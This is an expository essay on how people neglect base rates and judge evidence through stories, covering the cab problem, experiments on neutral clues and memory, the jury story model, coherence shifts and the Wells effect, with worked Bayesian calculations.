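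One description was of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation whose colleagues like him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to give no information about his profession, so the answers should again have been 30% and 70%, but the median was 50% in both groups. Participants apparently saw that the description favoured neither profession and took this to mean that the two were equally likely. The uninformative description led them to ignore the base rates, which they used when they had no description.

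Kahneman and Tversky had told participants that experts did this task very accurately, which may have made the descriptions seem more revealing than they were. That could explain some of the confidence about Jack, but it doesn't explain the answers about Dick.

The 1973 paper also contains an early version of the claim that confidence depends on coherence. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people trust a prediction more when the evidence behind it is consistent. For example, people are more confident predicting a B average for a student with two Bs than for a student with an A and a C. But evidence is often consistent because it is redundant. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with later grades. If the tests are uncorrelated, the best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.71 with grades. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, that figure is only 0.53.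 People will be more confident in the second pair because its scores agree more often, even though it predicts grades less accurately.

### The cab problem

The best-known example of base-rate neglect is a problem about a cab, with no personality sketch. In the wording that *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* reproduces, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tests the witness in similar light with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

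The prior odds that the cab is Blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "Blue" with probability 0.8 if the cab is Blue and 0.2 if it is Green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 60 to 85, or a probability of about 0.41, so the cab is more likely to be Green even though the witness said it was Blue.

Most people find this hard to believe. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem to 52 people with the colours swapped. The median answer was 80%, which 36% of them gave, and only about 10% came close to 41%. She points out that 80% is tempting because the witness is right 80% of the time, and so seems just as likely to be right this time. Imagining 100 accidents, with cabs of each colour in proportion to their numbers, helps show the error.

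| | Witness says "Blue" | Witness says "Green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab is Blue | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cab is Green | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness is right in 12 + 68 = 80 of the 100 accidents, but reports of "Green" are much more reliable than reports of "Blue". A report of "Green" is right 68 times out of 71, or 96% of the time. A report of "Blue" is right 12 times out of 29, or 41% of the time, because Blue cabs are so rare that most reports of them are mistakes about Green ones.

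Bar-Hillel reports that she and other researchers gave variations of the problem to about 350 people. They put the witness before the base rate, changed the base rate, and had the witness name the more common colour. The typical answer always matched the witness's accuracy, even when the witness was right only half the time. Such testimony gives no information about the colour, so the answer should have been the base rate. People typically answered 50% instead, as they did with Dick, where the evidence also favoured neither side.

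Many people seem to ignore the base rate because they think it doesn't matter. Lyon and Slovic (1976) let people choose between arguments that only the witness was relevant, that only the base rate was, or, correctly, that both were. Half chose the witness alone. Earlier, Hammerton (1973) had left the base rate out of a similar problem, and participants showed no sign of noticing.

People also neglect base rates when the problem has no witness. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, 80% of young adults are married and 20% are single, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. The median participant estimated that single people accounted for 75% of the suicides. The correct figure is 43%, because there are four times as many married people. The problem has no character or sequence of events, so good stories cannot be the only cause of base-rate neglect.

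### Base rates with a cause

Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem and rely on the most relevant one, combining two only if they seem equally relevant. On this account, people rely on the witness because the testimony is about the particular cab, while the sizes of the two fleets describe the city as a whole. If she is right, people should use a base rate when it seems relevant to the case, for example because it has a causal role. Her experiments confirmed that prediction.

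Icek Ajzen, a social psychologist, published similar results in the same year. He asked people to judge from short descriptions whether various students had passed an exam. Some learned that 75% of those who took the exam had failed. Others learned that a researcher who wanted to study failure had put together a sample in which 75% had failed. A student picked from either group is equally likely to have failed, but a high failure rate on the exam suggests that it was hard, whereas the researcher's choice of sample has no effect on anyone's marks. People's predictions followed the base rate more closely when it suggested a cause.

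People also mishandle the rate of false alarms. Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) rewrote a standard problem about breast cancer screening to give that rate a cause. In the usual version, some healthy women test positive for no stated reason. In theirs, harmless cysts cause the false alarms, which gives the reader a second possible explanation for a positive result. More people got the answer right with this version. McNair and Feeney (2015) found that the change helped mainly people who were already good with numbers, and in their second experiment it did not help overall.

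These results fit the idea that people judge by building a causal story, and suggest that doing so does not always lead them to ignore statistics. A hard exam can help explain why a student failed, and a cyst can help explain a false alarm. But people leave out a figure that explains nothing, even when it should affect their answer as much as one that does.

### How far the neglect goes

By the 1990s, textbooks commonly presented base-rate neglect as a general fact about human reasoning. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated it. He reviewed the experiments, including the one with engineers and lawyers, and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. In that experiment, the gap between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. He found that people give base rates more weight when they have learned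 them through experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the description.

Two experiments show that presentation matters. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suspected that people who only read about random sampling don't believe it. When participants drew the descriptions of engineers and lawyers themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule than to the pattern Kahneman and Tversky had reported. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) rewrote a medical diagnosis problem using numbers of people, and 76% of participants solved it, rising to 92% in the version that worked best. The table of 100 accidents above makes the cab problem easier in the same way.

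Koehler also objected to the standard researchers use to count answers as errors. He argued that few problems match the assumptions of Bayes' rule clearly enough for one answer to be correct. In the cab problem, for example, the court tested the witness with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued in 1983 that a witness in the street who knows Blue cabs are rare may say "Blue" only when very sure, which would make the report stronger evidence than the test's 4 to 1 ratio suggests. Each company's share of accidents may also differ from its share of the city's cabs if one company has worse drivers. Both doubts are fair, but they would justify an answer of exactly 80% only if they happened to cancel out the base rate completely.

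In their commentary *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, Thomsen and Borgida (1996) found Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and they defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. According to Koehler's reply, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, the commentators agreed that the evidence does not support simple conclusions about a general fallacy and that experiments should ideally come closer to real-life conditions.

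Base-rate neglect might also be less general than it seemed, because almost all the evidence came from problems with very low base rates and accurate tests, where ignoring the base rate causes the largest errors. Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tried a much wider range of problems and analysed each person separately. Neglect appeared across this range, but it was far from universal. One group ignored the base rate almost entirely, and a model that adds the pieces of information instead of multiplying them best described their judgements. Another group took almost full account of the base rate, and was best described by Bayes' rule.

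This split makes averages misleading. If half of a group ignores the base rate and the other half uses it correctly, the group's average will make it look as if everyone gives it some weight but too little, even though nobody does. Koehler's claim that people almost always use base rates may therefore hold for most groups even if many people in them ignore base rates.

### The same numbers with and without a story

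The cab problem is a small story, but the experiments so far can't show whether that matters because they didn't include a plain version with the same numbers. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How People Use Statistics*. Some participants got a cab problem in which 25% of cabs are Green and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports a Green cab. Others got a problem in which a computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B otherwise, then draws a green ball from the chosen urn. Urn A holds 80% green balls and urn B holds 20%. The correct probability that the cab was Green, or that the ball came from urn A, is 57%.

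Few people gave the correct answer in either version. Answers to the urn problem clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. Their average, 52%, was close to correct, although hardly anyone gave that answer. In the cab version, many more people answered around 80%, and almost nobody answered 50%. When the same people answered both versions, much of the shift came from individuals who gave the base rate for the urns and the witness's accuracy for the cabs. The split that Stengård and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to be just a fixed difference between two kinds of people.

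The cab story made the neglect worse, but perhaps not because it was a story. Bordalo and colleagues think each wording draws attention to one feature of the problem and away from the others. The urn version describes the contents of each urn, so people think about which urn the computer chose. The cab version describes how often the witness's report matches the truth, so people think about the match. To test this, the researchers reworded the urn problem, without adding a plot or people, so that a ball "matched" the colour of its jar 80% of the time. Answers of 80% had been slightly rarer than answers of 25% in the original urn problem, but with the new wording they were more than twice as common.

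They also reworded the cab story but kept its numbers. In the new version, the court found the witness "very unreliable", able to name the right colour "only about 80% of the time", and the text stressed that the large majority of cabs were blue. More people then answered with the base rate and fewer with the witness's accuracy. The story and evidence were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the wording emphasised.

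Phrasing problems as frequencies is not a complete remedy either. When Bordalo and colleagues did so but left the alternative hypothesis out of the question, many people simply multiplied the base rate by the witness's accuracy and gave that as their answer. With the numbers above, that gives 20% instead of 57%.

### Clues that mean nothing

In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) studied the true but irrelevant details that surround the evidence in a story. In their experiment at the University of Siena, 379 people tried to work out which of two hypotheses was true. They received ten signals, one at a time, and after each one moved a slider to show how probable they thought each hypothesis was. They earned more for more accurate answers.

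One group read about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Some clues incriminated a suspect, such as gambling debts or a heavy bag carried home on the night of a burglary. Other clues were neutral and pointed to neither suspect, such as the mayor offering a reward or the thief taking a rare collection of coins. A second group read the same story and incriminating clues, but saw a message that there was no new information in place of each neutral clue. A third group saw coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, with white balls in place of the neutral clues.

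The statistics were identical for everyone, and participants knew them. Each round had a 45% chance of a clue against the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of a clue against the innocent one and a 25% chance of a neutral signal. A clue against a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5. A neutral signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so nobody should change their answer after seeing it.

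| | Changed answer after a neutral signal | Average size of change | People who best fit a "reset to 0.5" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft story with neutral clues | 76.3% | 0.142 | 36.7% |
| Same story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 0.051 | 8.9% |
| Urns with white balls | 63.6% | 0.103 | 21.6% |

The percentages in the first column include a lot of fidgeting, since people moved the slider 61.7% of the time even after a message that there was nothing new. The size and direction of the changes separate the groups more clearly. After a neutral clue in the story, many people moved the slider to exactly 0.5, often from far away.

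Suppose a participant begins undecided and then sees three more clues against one suspect than against the other. Each clue multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, so the odds that this suspect is guilty are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 0.77. The participant then reads that the mayor has offered a reward, and moves the slider to 0.5. One more clue against the same suspect should raise the probability from 0.77 to 0.84, but a participant who starts again from 0.5 reaches only 0.60. In the experiment, the answers that followed a reset were on average close to what Bayes' rule gives for someone starting again from 0.5, and far from what it gives for someone returning to their earlier view.

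Neutral clues wiped out confidence that participants had good reason to hold, which the simple thesis that a better story produces more confidence does not predict. A crime story with a missing coin collection and a worried mayor is richer than one in which some rounds bring no news. If people took richness for truth, the extra details should have made them surer of whichever suspect they already favoured. Albertazzi and colleagues expected something close to this, and preregistered the hypothesis that neutral clues would strengthen existing beliefs. In a simulation based on the results, it took a median of 74 signals to become 95% sure of one suspect with neutral clues in the story, and 42 with "no information" messages in their place. Someone who wanted to protect a guilty suspect could therefore make people less sure of that person's guilt by adding true but neutral details.

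There is strong evidence that people reset more often after neutral clues than after "no information" messages. The difference was 15 to 28 percentage points, and it was statistically significant except where the evidence was most lopsided, for which there were few observations. The evidence that people reset more often in a story than in an abstract problem is weaker. More people fitted the reset rule in the story than with the urns, but Albertazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in how often resets happened at any level of accumulated evidence.

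It is also unclear how far the resets reflect real changes of belief. Under the payment rule, an answer of 0.5 earned 75 points out of 100 no matter who was guilty, so a participant who suddenly felt unsure what the clues implied could choose it as the safe option. Albertazzi and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure how uncertain people felt. Even if they are right, the neutral clues still caused the resets, because people who saw "no information" messages had the same safe option and rarely took it.

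The story did inflate confidence in another way. After clues that named a suspect, people in all three groups adjusted their estimates too much, and those who read the story with neutral clues adjusted theirs the most. For someone starting at 0.5, one such clue should raise the probability to 0.60. The fitted averages imply about 0.66 for the urns and 0.71 for the story. Perhaps participants couldn't ignore what such clues would mean in real life, where carrying a heavy bag home on the night of a burglary is much stronger evidence of guilt than a ratio of 3 to 2 implies.

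The neutral clues had no connection with either suspect. They added detail without making either version of the crime more coherent, since a mayor's reward gives neither man a motive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that any added detail makes people more confident. But it doesn't test Kahneman's claim, which is about details that fit one story particularly well even though their likelihood ratio is one.

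### Dilution

Psychologists had known since the 1970s that irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) named this the dilution effect. If people learn a relevant fact about a person and then several irrelevant ones, they make less extreme predictions than if they learn the relevant fact alone. In most studies the irrelevant facts were personal details, and researchers relied on people's own judgments that they were irrelevant. Albertazzi and colleagues note that the size of the effect therefore depends on how typical the details make the person seem and on why people think they are being given those details. Someone who expects a speaker to say relevant things may reasonably take a string of trivial facts as a sign that the speaker had nothing more damning to report.

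Studies with urns avoid this difficulty because the contents of the urns determine what counts as irrelevant. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that neutral samples moved people's answers towards 0.5. LaBella and D. J. Koehler (2004) did not find this effect in a similar task where people revised their judgments step by step, and people largely ignored the neutral evidence. Both teams chose the sequences of samples in advance. Albertazzi and colleagues generated theirs at random from the stated probabilities, and about a fifth of the people in their urn group fitted the reset rule. Because these results are mixed, the dilution effect is not well established in abstract problems. It may depend on details such as whether people believe the samples are random.

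A reset is also more drastic than dilution, because it discards everything learned so far, while dilution moves a belief only part of the way back towards 0.5. This resembles the answers about Dick, where a worthless description led people to answer 50% and forget about the 30 engineers. But answers of 50% nearly disappeared when Bordalo and colleagues reworded the urn problem as a story about cabs. That story includes a witness who identifies one answer, and people went with the witness. The three experiments suggest that people respond to the most prominent information, giving it too much weight when it favours one answer and perhaps concluding that they know nothing when it favours none.

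### What people remember

In the theft experiment, participants saw reminders of every earlier clue on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain the resets. Outside the laboratory, people often hear a statistic one day and need it on another. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, studied the effect of such a delay. Participants learned about reviews of imaginary products, sometimes from a statistic about many reviews and sometimes from a story, a single review describing what had happened to the customer. They estimated how likely another review was to be positive, both immediately and a day later.

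After a day, the effect of the statistics on people's estimates had shrunk by 73%, and the effect of the stories by only 32%. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann attributed the difference to how people retrieve memories. People recalled a story more easily when its content resembled the question that prompted them, and less easily when they had similar but irrelevant memories. A question about a restaurant can bring to mind a review about undercooked fish, while a percentage is hard to distinguish from other percentages in memory.

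Base-rate neglect can therefore arise even when people weigh the evidence correctly. A person who gives a statistic and an anecdote their proper weight on Monday may remember little but the anecdote on Tuesday. Presenting the base rate as a frequency or giving it a causal explanation may help people use it while they can see it, but they also have to remember it when they make the decision.

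## Mock jurors who decide by building a story

Jurors have this memory problem in an extreme form. They listen for days or weeks to witnesses who each know part of what happened and who may testify out of chronological order, and they decide only at the end. In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors cope by turning the evidence into a story and then base the verdict on the story instead of the evidence. The Open University's *Jury decision making* calls this "story model" the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide. The model implies a testable prediction, that a side should win more verdicts when its story is better, even if the evidence stays the same.

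### From evidence to verdict

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divide a juror's work into three stages. Much of their research used a real murder case in which Johnson stabbed Caldwell to death outside a bar where the two men had argued earlier that night. The prosecution called the killing first-degree murder, and the defence called it self-defence.

In the first stage, the juror builds a story about what happened from the testimony, knowledge of similar events, and a general expectation that in a story something sets events off, people form goals and act on them, and consequences follow. Any of these parts can itself be a smaller story, such as the quarrel inside the bar. When the testimony leaves out a part that a story should have, the juror notices the gap and fills it with an inference.

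In the second stage, the judge explains the possible verdicts, and the juror tries to learn each one as a list of conditions about the culprit's identity, mental state, circumstances and actions. In the third stage, the juror looks for the verdict that fits the story best. If Johnson is pinned against a wall in the story, for example, the juror must decide whether that counts as being unable to escape, which self-defence may require. A juror whose story doesn't meet every condition of a guilty verdict beyond a reasonable doubt should acquit.

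Pennington and Hastie expect most disagreements between jurors to arise in the first stage. In rival mathematical models, a juror gives each piece of evidence a value and combines the values. A piece of evidence has no value of its own in the story model, because its meaning depends on the statements around it.

The story can also distort how jurors understand the law. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe jurors struggling with an instruction that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". The jurors imagined what the defendant could have done before the fight, and often concluded that he should never have been there. This misreads the instruction to mean that he lost the right to claim self-defence simply by being at the scene.

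### What makes a juror confident

*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) defines the "certainty principles" that govern which story a juror accepts and how firmly. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. Coherence again consists of consistency, plausibility and completeness. A consistent story must also not contradict the evidence the juror believes, and a story is less complete if coincidences, rather than motives and plans, connect its parts. Uniqueness is the absence of another coherent story. A juror accepts the story with the best coverage and coherence, but will be less sure of it if a second story is also coherent.

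Most of these principles have a rough counterpart in Bayes' rule. Coverage is related to how probable the evidence would be if the story were true, plausibility to how probable the story was before the juror heard the evidence, and uniqueness to how the alternative stories compare on both measures. A juror who followed these three principles carefully might end up close to the right answer.

Completeness is harder to justify, because a juror who guesses at a motive makes the story more complete but less probable, as in the Mr P problem. Completeness still has some value, since most murderers have a motive, and a case looks weaker if the police have searched for one and found nothing. But a guessed motive makes the story feel just as complete as a discovered one.

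### Interviews and a surprise memory test

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, showed a filmed murder trial to people from jury pools, then interviewed them at length about the evidence, the possible verdicts and the legal procedure. The participants summarized the evidence as stories. People who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they didn't differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or applied the standard of proof.

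*Psychology in the Jury Room*, a column from the Geophysical Institute, reports that 45% of the events jurors mentioned in these interviews to explain their decisions had not appeared in the testimony. As a group, the jurors recalled 93% of the facts, so inattention doesn't explain the additions. One of the invented events could decide the verdict. The testimony left it unclear whether the defendant had gone home to fetch his knife after the argument or had it with him all along. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume he had fetched it, which implied that he had planned the killing. Working-class jurors more readily believed that a man might routinely carry a knife. Each group used something like a base rate drawn from the people it knew, and at least one of those base rates was wrong for the defendant.

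Asking people to explain a decision may prompt them to form a story they didn't have before. Pennington and Hastie's next study, published in 1988, avoided this problem with a memory test. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), participants read 119 statements from the Johnson trial, gave a verdict, and then took an unexpected test of which sentences they had read. People who had voted guilty recognised more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also mistakenly recognised more sentences that they had not read but that followed from that story. People who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

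So people form stories without an interviewer's help, and afterwards can't easily separate what they heard from what they added. This doesn't show that the story produced the verdict because, as Pennington and Hastie pointed out, people could have decided first and then built a story to justify the decision.

### The same evidence in two orders

To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied the order of the evidence, making one side's story easier or harder to build without changing the evidence itself. They had 130 college students listen to a recorded summary of the Johnson trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence, and choose between murder and not guilty. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the real trial. The table gives the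 share of students in each group who voted guilty.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's statements in story order raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points when the defence was in witness order and by 28 when it was in story order. The same change to the defence's statements lowered the rate by 32 points when the prosecution was in witness order and by 19 when it was in story order. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 30 students, but the 47-point gap between the arrangements most and least favourable to the prosecution is very large given that everyone heard the same hundred statements.

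Conviction rates of 31% and 78% can't both be right for the same body of evidence. Story order may have misled people, or it may have helped them see how strong a case was, since someone who hears the facts in a jumble may miss real connections between them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because nobody knows which verdict was correct. Bornstein and Greene, in *Jury Decision Making*, regard this as the greatest difficulty in assessing juries, as later evidence such as a DNA test rarely settles the matter.

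Better memory doesn't seem to explain the effect. In the first experiment of *Explaining the Evidence* (1992), Pennington and Hastie again changed the verdicts by varying how easily people could construct a story. This also changed the influence of evidence about a witness's credibility. Yet all the groups remembered the evidence equally well.

The results on confidence fit the model less well. By the uniqueness principle, people who hear two well-ordered stories should be less sure of either, but the students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, but took it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. That may be true, but the effect is the opposite of what their principle implies. Perhaps people feel surer of a choice when they understand the alternative they are rejecting.

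Later experiments looked at how lawyers might use these effects. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) reports an unpublished study in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story and 40% when it had prepared them for the defence's. The reported test statistic matches groups of only 20 people. Hastie also argues that a weak defence story is worse for the defendant than none. In his laboratory, 48 to 54% of mock jurors convicted after a weak defence story and 42 to 45% after no story, but the difference was not statistically reliable. He cites McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) for a similar result. If the effect is real, jurors are not necessarily making a mistake. A defendant with a good explanation would presumably have given it, so a poor one is some evidence that no better one exists.

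### One judgment or many

The other two experiments in *Explaining the Evidence* varied when people had to give an opinion. Some made a single global judgment at the end of the case, and Pennington and Hastie found that the story model described these judgments better than models in which people update a probability as they go. Others gave a new judgment after each block of evidence. An "anchor and adjust" model described those better. In its simplest form, a person starts from the current opinion and moves part of the way towards whatever the new item suggests by itself:

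new opinion = old opinion + w × (value of the item − old opinion)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far each item moves the opinion. Story completeness affected decisions more in the conditions where people were more likely to build stories.

Asking for judgments along the way may therefore make people rely less on a story, but it doesn't make them follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror puts the probability of guilt at 0.8 and then hears a weakly incriminating fact, one that would have moved an undecided person to 0.6. With w at 0.25, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.75, so the juror becomes less sure of guilt after hearing evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, the fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. This is similar to the dilution effect, except that the added fact is weak rather than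 irrelevant.

The order and the timing of the questions both affected the verdict, even though neither was evidence about Johnson. A court could ask jurors to assess the evidence in stages so that they rely less on a single story, but this would replace one source of error with another.

### Evidence that changes to fit the verdict

In the story model as described so far, people use the evidence to build a story and the story to reach a verdict. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, argued that an emerging verdict also changes how people view the evidence. These changes are called coherence shifts.

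Their first experiment used an invented libel case. A shareholder called Smith posts a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapses, and the company goes bankrupt and sues. The two sides disagree on six points: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether he broke a company rule, whether society benefits from free speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

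Before they heard of Quest, 54 students used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate their agreement with statements that raised each of these points in unrelated situations. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Their ratings shifted towards the side they had chosen. In later experiments, the shifts affected decisions about a second case on different legal issues, and people misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to their final ones.

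The students were almost evenly split. Six changed sides partway through, and of the rest, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Yet 75% rated their confidence at one of the top two points on a five-point scale. This fits Kahneman's claim that people's confidence reflects the coherence of a story, though here the students seem to have produced much of the coherence themselves by revising their view of the arguments.

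The students might have changed their views of the arguments only to justify a decision they had already made. To check, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of them to delay their verdict because a ruling in a related case was on its way, and asked them in the meantime which way they were leaning and what they thought of each argument. Simon and colleagues (2004) report that most of the shift had happened before anybody committed to a verdict. But the students already had a preference by then, so the result doesn't show that their views shifted before they favored a side.

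People often have good reason to change their view of one piece of evidence in light of the rest. If a security camera shows the suspect in another city, a juror should conclude that the eyewitness was probably mistaken. Some of the shifts in the Quest case are hard to defend in this way. Whether the Internet resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether Smith was spiteful, so a student who comes to favour Quest on one question has no reason to move towards Quest on the other.

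Such shifts also make people count their opinions as evidence. Suppose two jurors begin undecided and hear two facts, one that should double the odds of guilt and one that should halve them. Both should end undecided. But suppose the first juror hears the incriminating fact first, leans towards guilt and then dismisses the other fact as neutral. The first juror finishes at 2 to 1 for guilt. The second juror, who hears the facts in the opposite order and makes the same mistake, finishes at 2 to 1 for innocence.

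Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested whether people distort evidence towards the side they already favour while they are still hearing a case. According to a release on Newswise, students first watched the video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which warns against hasty conclusions. They then read witness affidavits and marked, for each one, which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how sure they were. The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 people from jury pools. HealthDay's *I, the Jury, Could Be Biased* reports that 85% of this second sample distorted the evidence, and that the more confident they were, the more they distorted it. Carlson attributed this to people wanting all the information to fit together as a story.

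The effect doesn't seem to depend on the evidence being finely balanced. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* describes experiments in which changing the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof changed how many people chose each verdict but left the pattern of shifts the same. When people switched sides, their view of the facts switched too. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) argues that this process leads to systematic legal errors because jurors come to overestimate how strongly the facts support their decision.

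### A network that settles on a story

Holyoak and Simon explained coherence shifts with a kind of network that the philosopher Paul Thagard had used in ECHO, a computer program he published in 1989. Each unit stands for a claim, such as "Johnson planned the killing" or "Caldwell attacked first". A positive link joins a hypothesis to each piece of evidence it explains, and a negative link joins claims that contradict each other or compete. Each unit has an activation between −1 and 1, which represents how far the claim is accepted. Units for pieces of evidence receive a small extra input, so that observed facts get some acceptance of their own.

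The program updates every unit over and over until the activations stop changing. At each step it first multiplies the activation of every neighbouring unit by the weight of the link to it and adds up the results. If this net input is positive, the rule is:

new activation = (1 − decay) × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

If it is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1), which pushes the activation down towards −1.

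Suppose, with invented numbers, that "planned killing" starts with an activation of 0.2 and explains two facts, while "self-defence" starts at 0.1 and explains one. Each fact has an activation of 0.6. Positive links have a weight of 0.05, the negative link between the two hypotheses has a weight of −0.2, and decay is 0.05. The net input to "planned killing" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, so its activation rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.222. The net input to "self-defence" is 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.01, so its activation falls to 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.084. The gap has widened, and at the next step the leading hypothesis will suppress the other a little more.

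Because the links work in both directions, a hypothesis that gains strength also strengthens the facts it explains, and one that loses strength stops supporting them. The resulting coherence shifts can turn a small initial difference into a clear decision and change the weight of the evidence to match, much as the students reached confident verdicts on a case that divided them almost equally.

*The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* describes running ECHO on stories that Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors had told about a trial. The program reached the same verdicts as the jurors. This shows that the links within a juror's story are enough to produce that juror's verdict, without any probabilities. It is weaker evidence about how jurors think, because the program started from finished stories, and a story in which Johnson fetches a knife to kill Caldwell already largely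 settles the verdict. Two of the jurors had reached very different verdicts. Linking their stories to the same inconsistent trial testimony made both stories more coherent, even though they were incompatible with each other.

### Explaining something makes it easier to believe

A juror who builds a story has to explain how the crime could have happened, and explaining how something could have happened is enough to make people more confident that it did. Derek Koehler (1991) reviewed the evidence in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. In one study, by Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why some later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide, might have happened. They then thought the event more likely, although they knew the experimenters had no idea whether it had happened. In another, Carroll (1978)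 asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they became more inclined to expect the result they had imagined.

Koehler argued that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume that it is true. While they do so, they see the problem differently, interpret evidence in the hypothesis's favour and look for more evidence that supports it. Some of these effects persist after they have finished explaining, so the first story a juror constructs would have an advantage over later ones. Koehler's account also suggests that having people explain the opposite hypothesis as well would counter this bias.

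People can learn something by explaining how an outcome could happen. Someone who looks for a way a bankrupt firm could recover, and finds an easy one, has discovered a possibility worth taking into account. But people can find a decent explanation for most outcomes, including incompatible ones, so finding one is usually weak evidence for that outcome.

### When a good probability is not enough

Jurors can also refuse to act on a probability they accept. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability*, Wells (1992) asked people to judge a lawsuit in which a bus killed a woman's dog. In one version, the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. In another, an attendant had identified a Blue bus, although his records were wrong 20% of the time. People put the probability that a Blue bus was responsible at about 80% in both versions. Most found the company liable based on the attendant's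 evidence, but few did based on the traffic figures. Psychologists call this the Wells effect.

This is different from base-rate neglect, because people used the base rate correctly to estimate the probability but wouldn't hold a company liable based on it. Wells suggested that evidence moves a verdict only if people think the evidence itself depends on what happened. If a Grey bus killed the dog, the attendant made a mistake, but the Blue Bus Company still runs 80% of the buses. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) favoured an explanation closer to the story model, in which jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the other company's bus hitting the dog. An identification makes that harder to imagine, while a traffic figure does not.

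The reluctance may be rational. A court that relied on traffic figures would hold the Blue Bus Company liable for every unexplained accident on the road, including the 20% that its competitor caused, and the competitor would never pay. But that argument concerns fairness and incentives, and the two versions are equally informative about which company's bus it was.

### Whether courts should decide by comparing stories

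Some legal scholars think jurors are right to compare stories. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo defend this view, which they call relative plausibility, in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019). They argue that in a civil trial, the side with the more plausible explanation of the evidence should win. In a criminal trial, jurors should convict only if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that is consistent with innocence. The criminal standard looks much like Pennington and Hastie's uniqueness principle, except that a second coherent story should prevent a conviction rather than just lower the jurors' confidence in it.

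Allen and Pardo offer this partly as a description of what courts do, since lawyers on each side present explanations and hardly ever give probabilities. They also think it deals better with claims that have several parts. Suppose a plaintiff must prove both that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury, and the probability of each is 0.7. Each part meets a standard of more than 0.5, but if the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the plaintiff should lose. On Allen and Pardo's view this puzzle doesn't arise, because jurors compare the plaintiff's whole account with the defendant's, which also has several parts that might be wrong.

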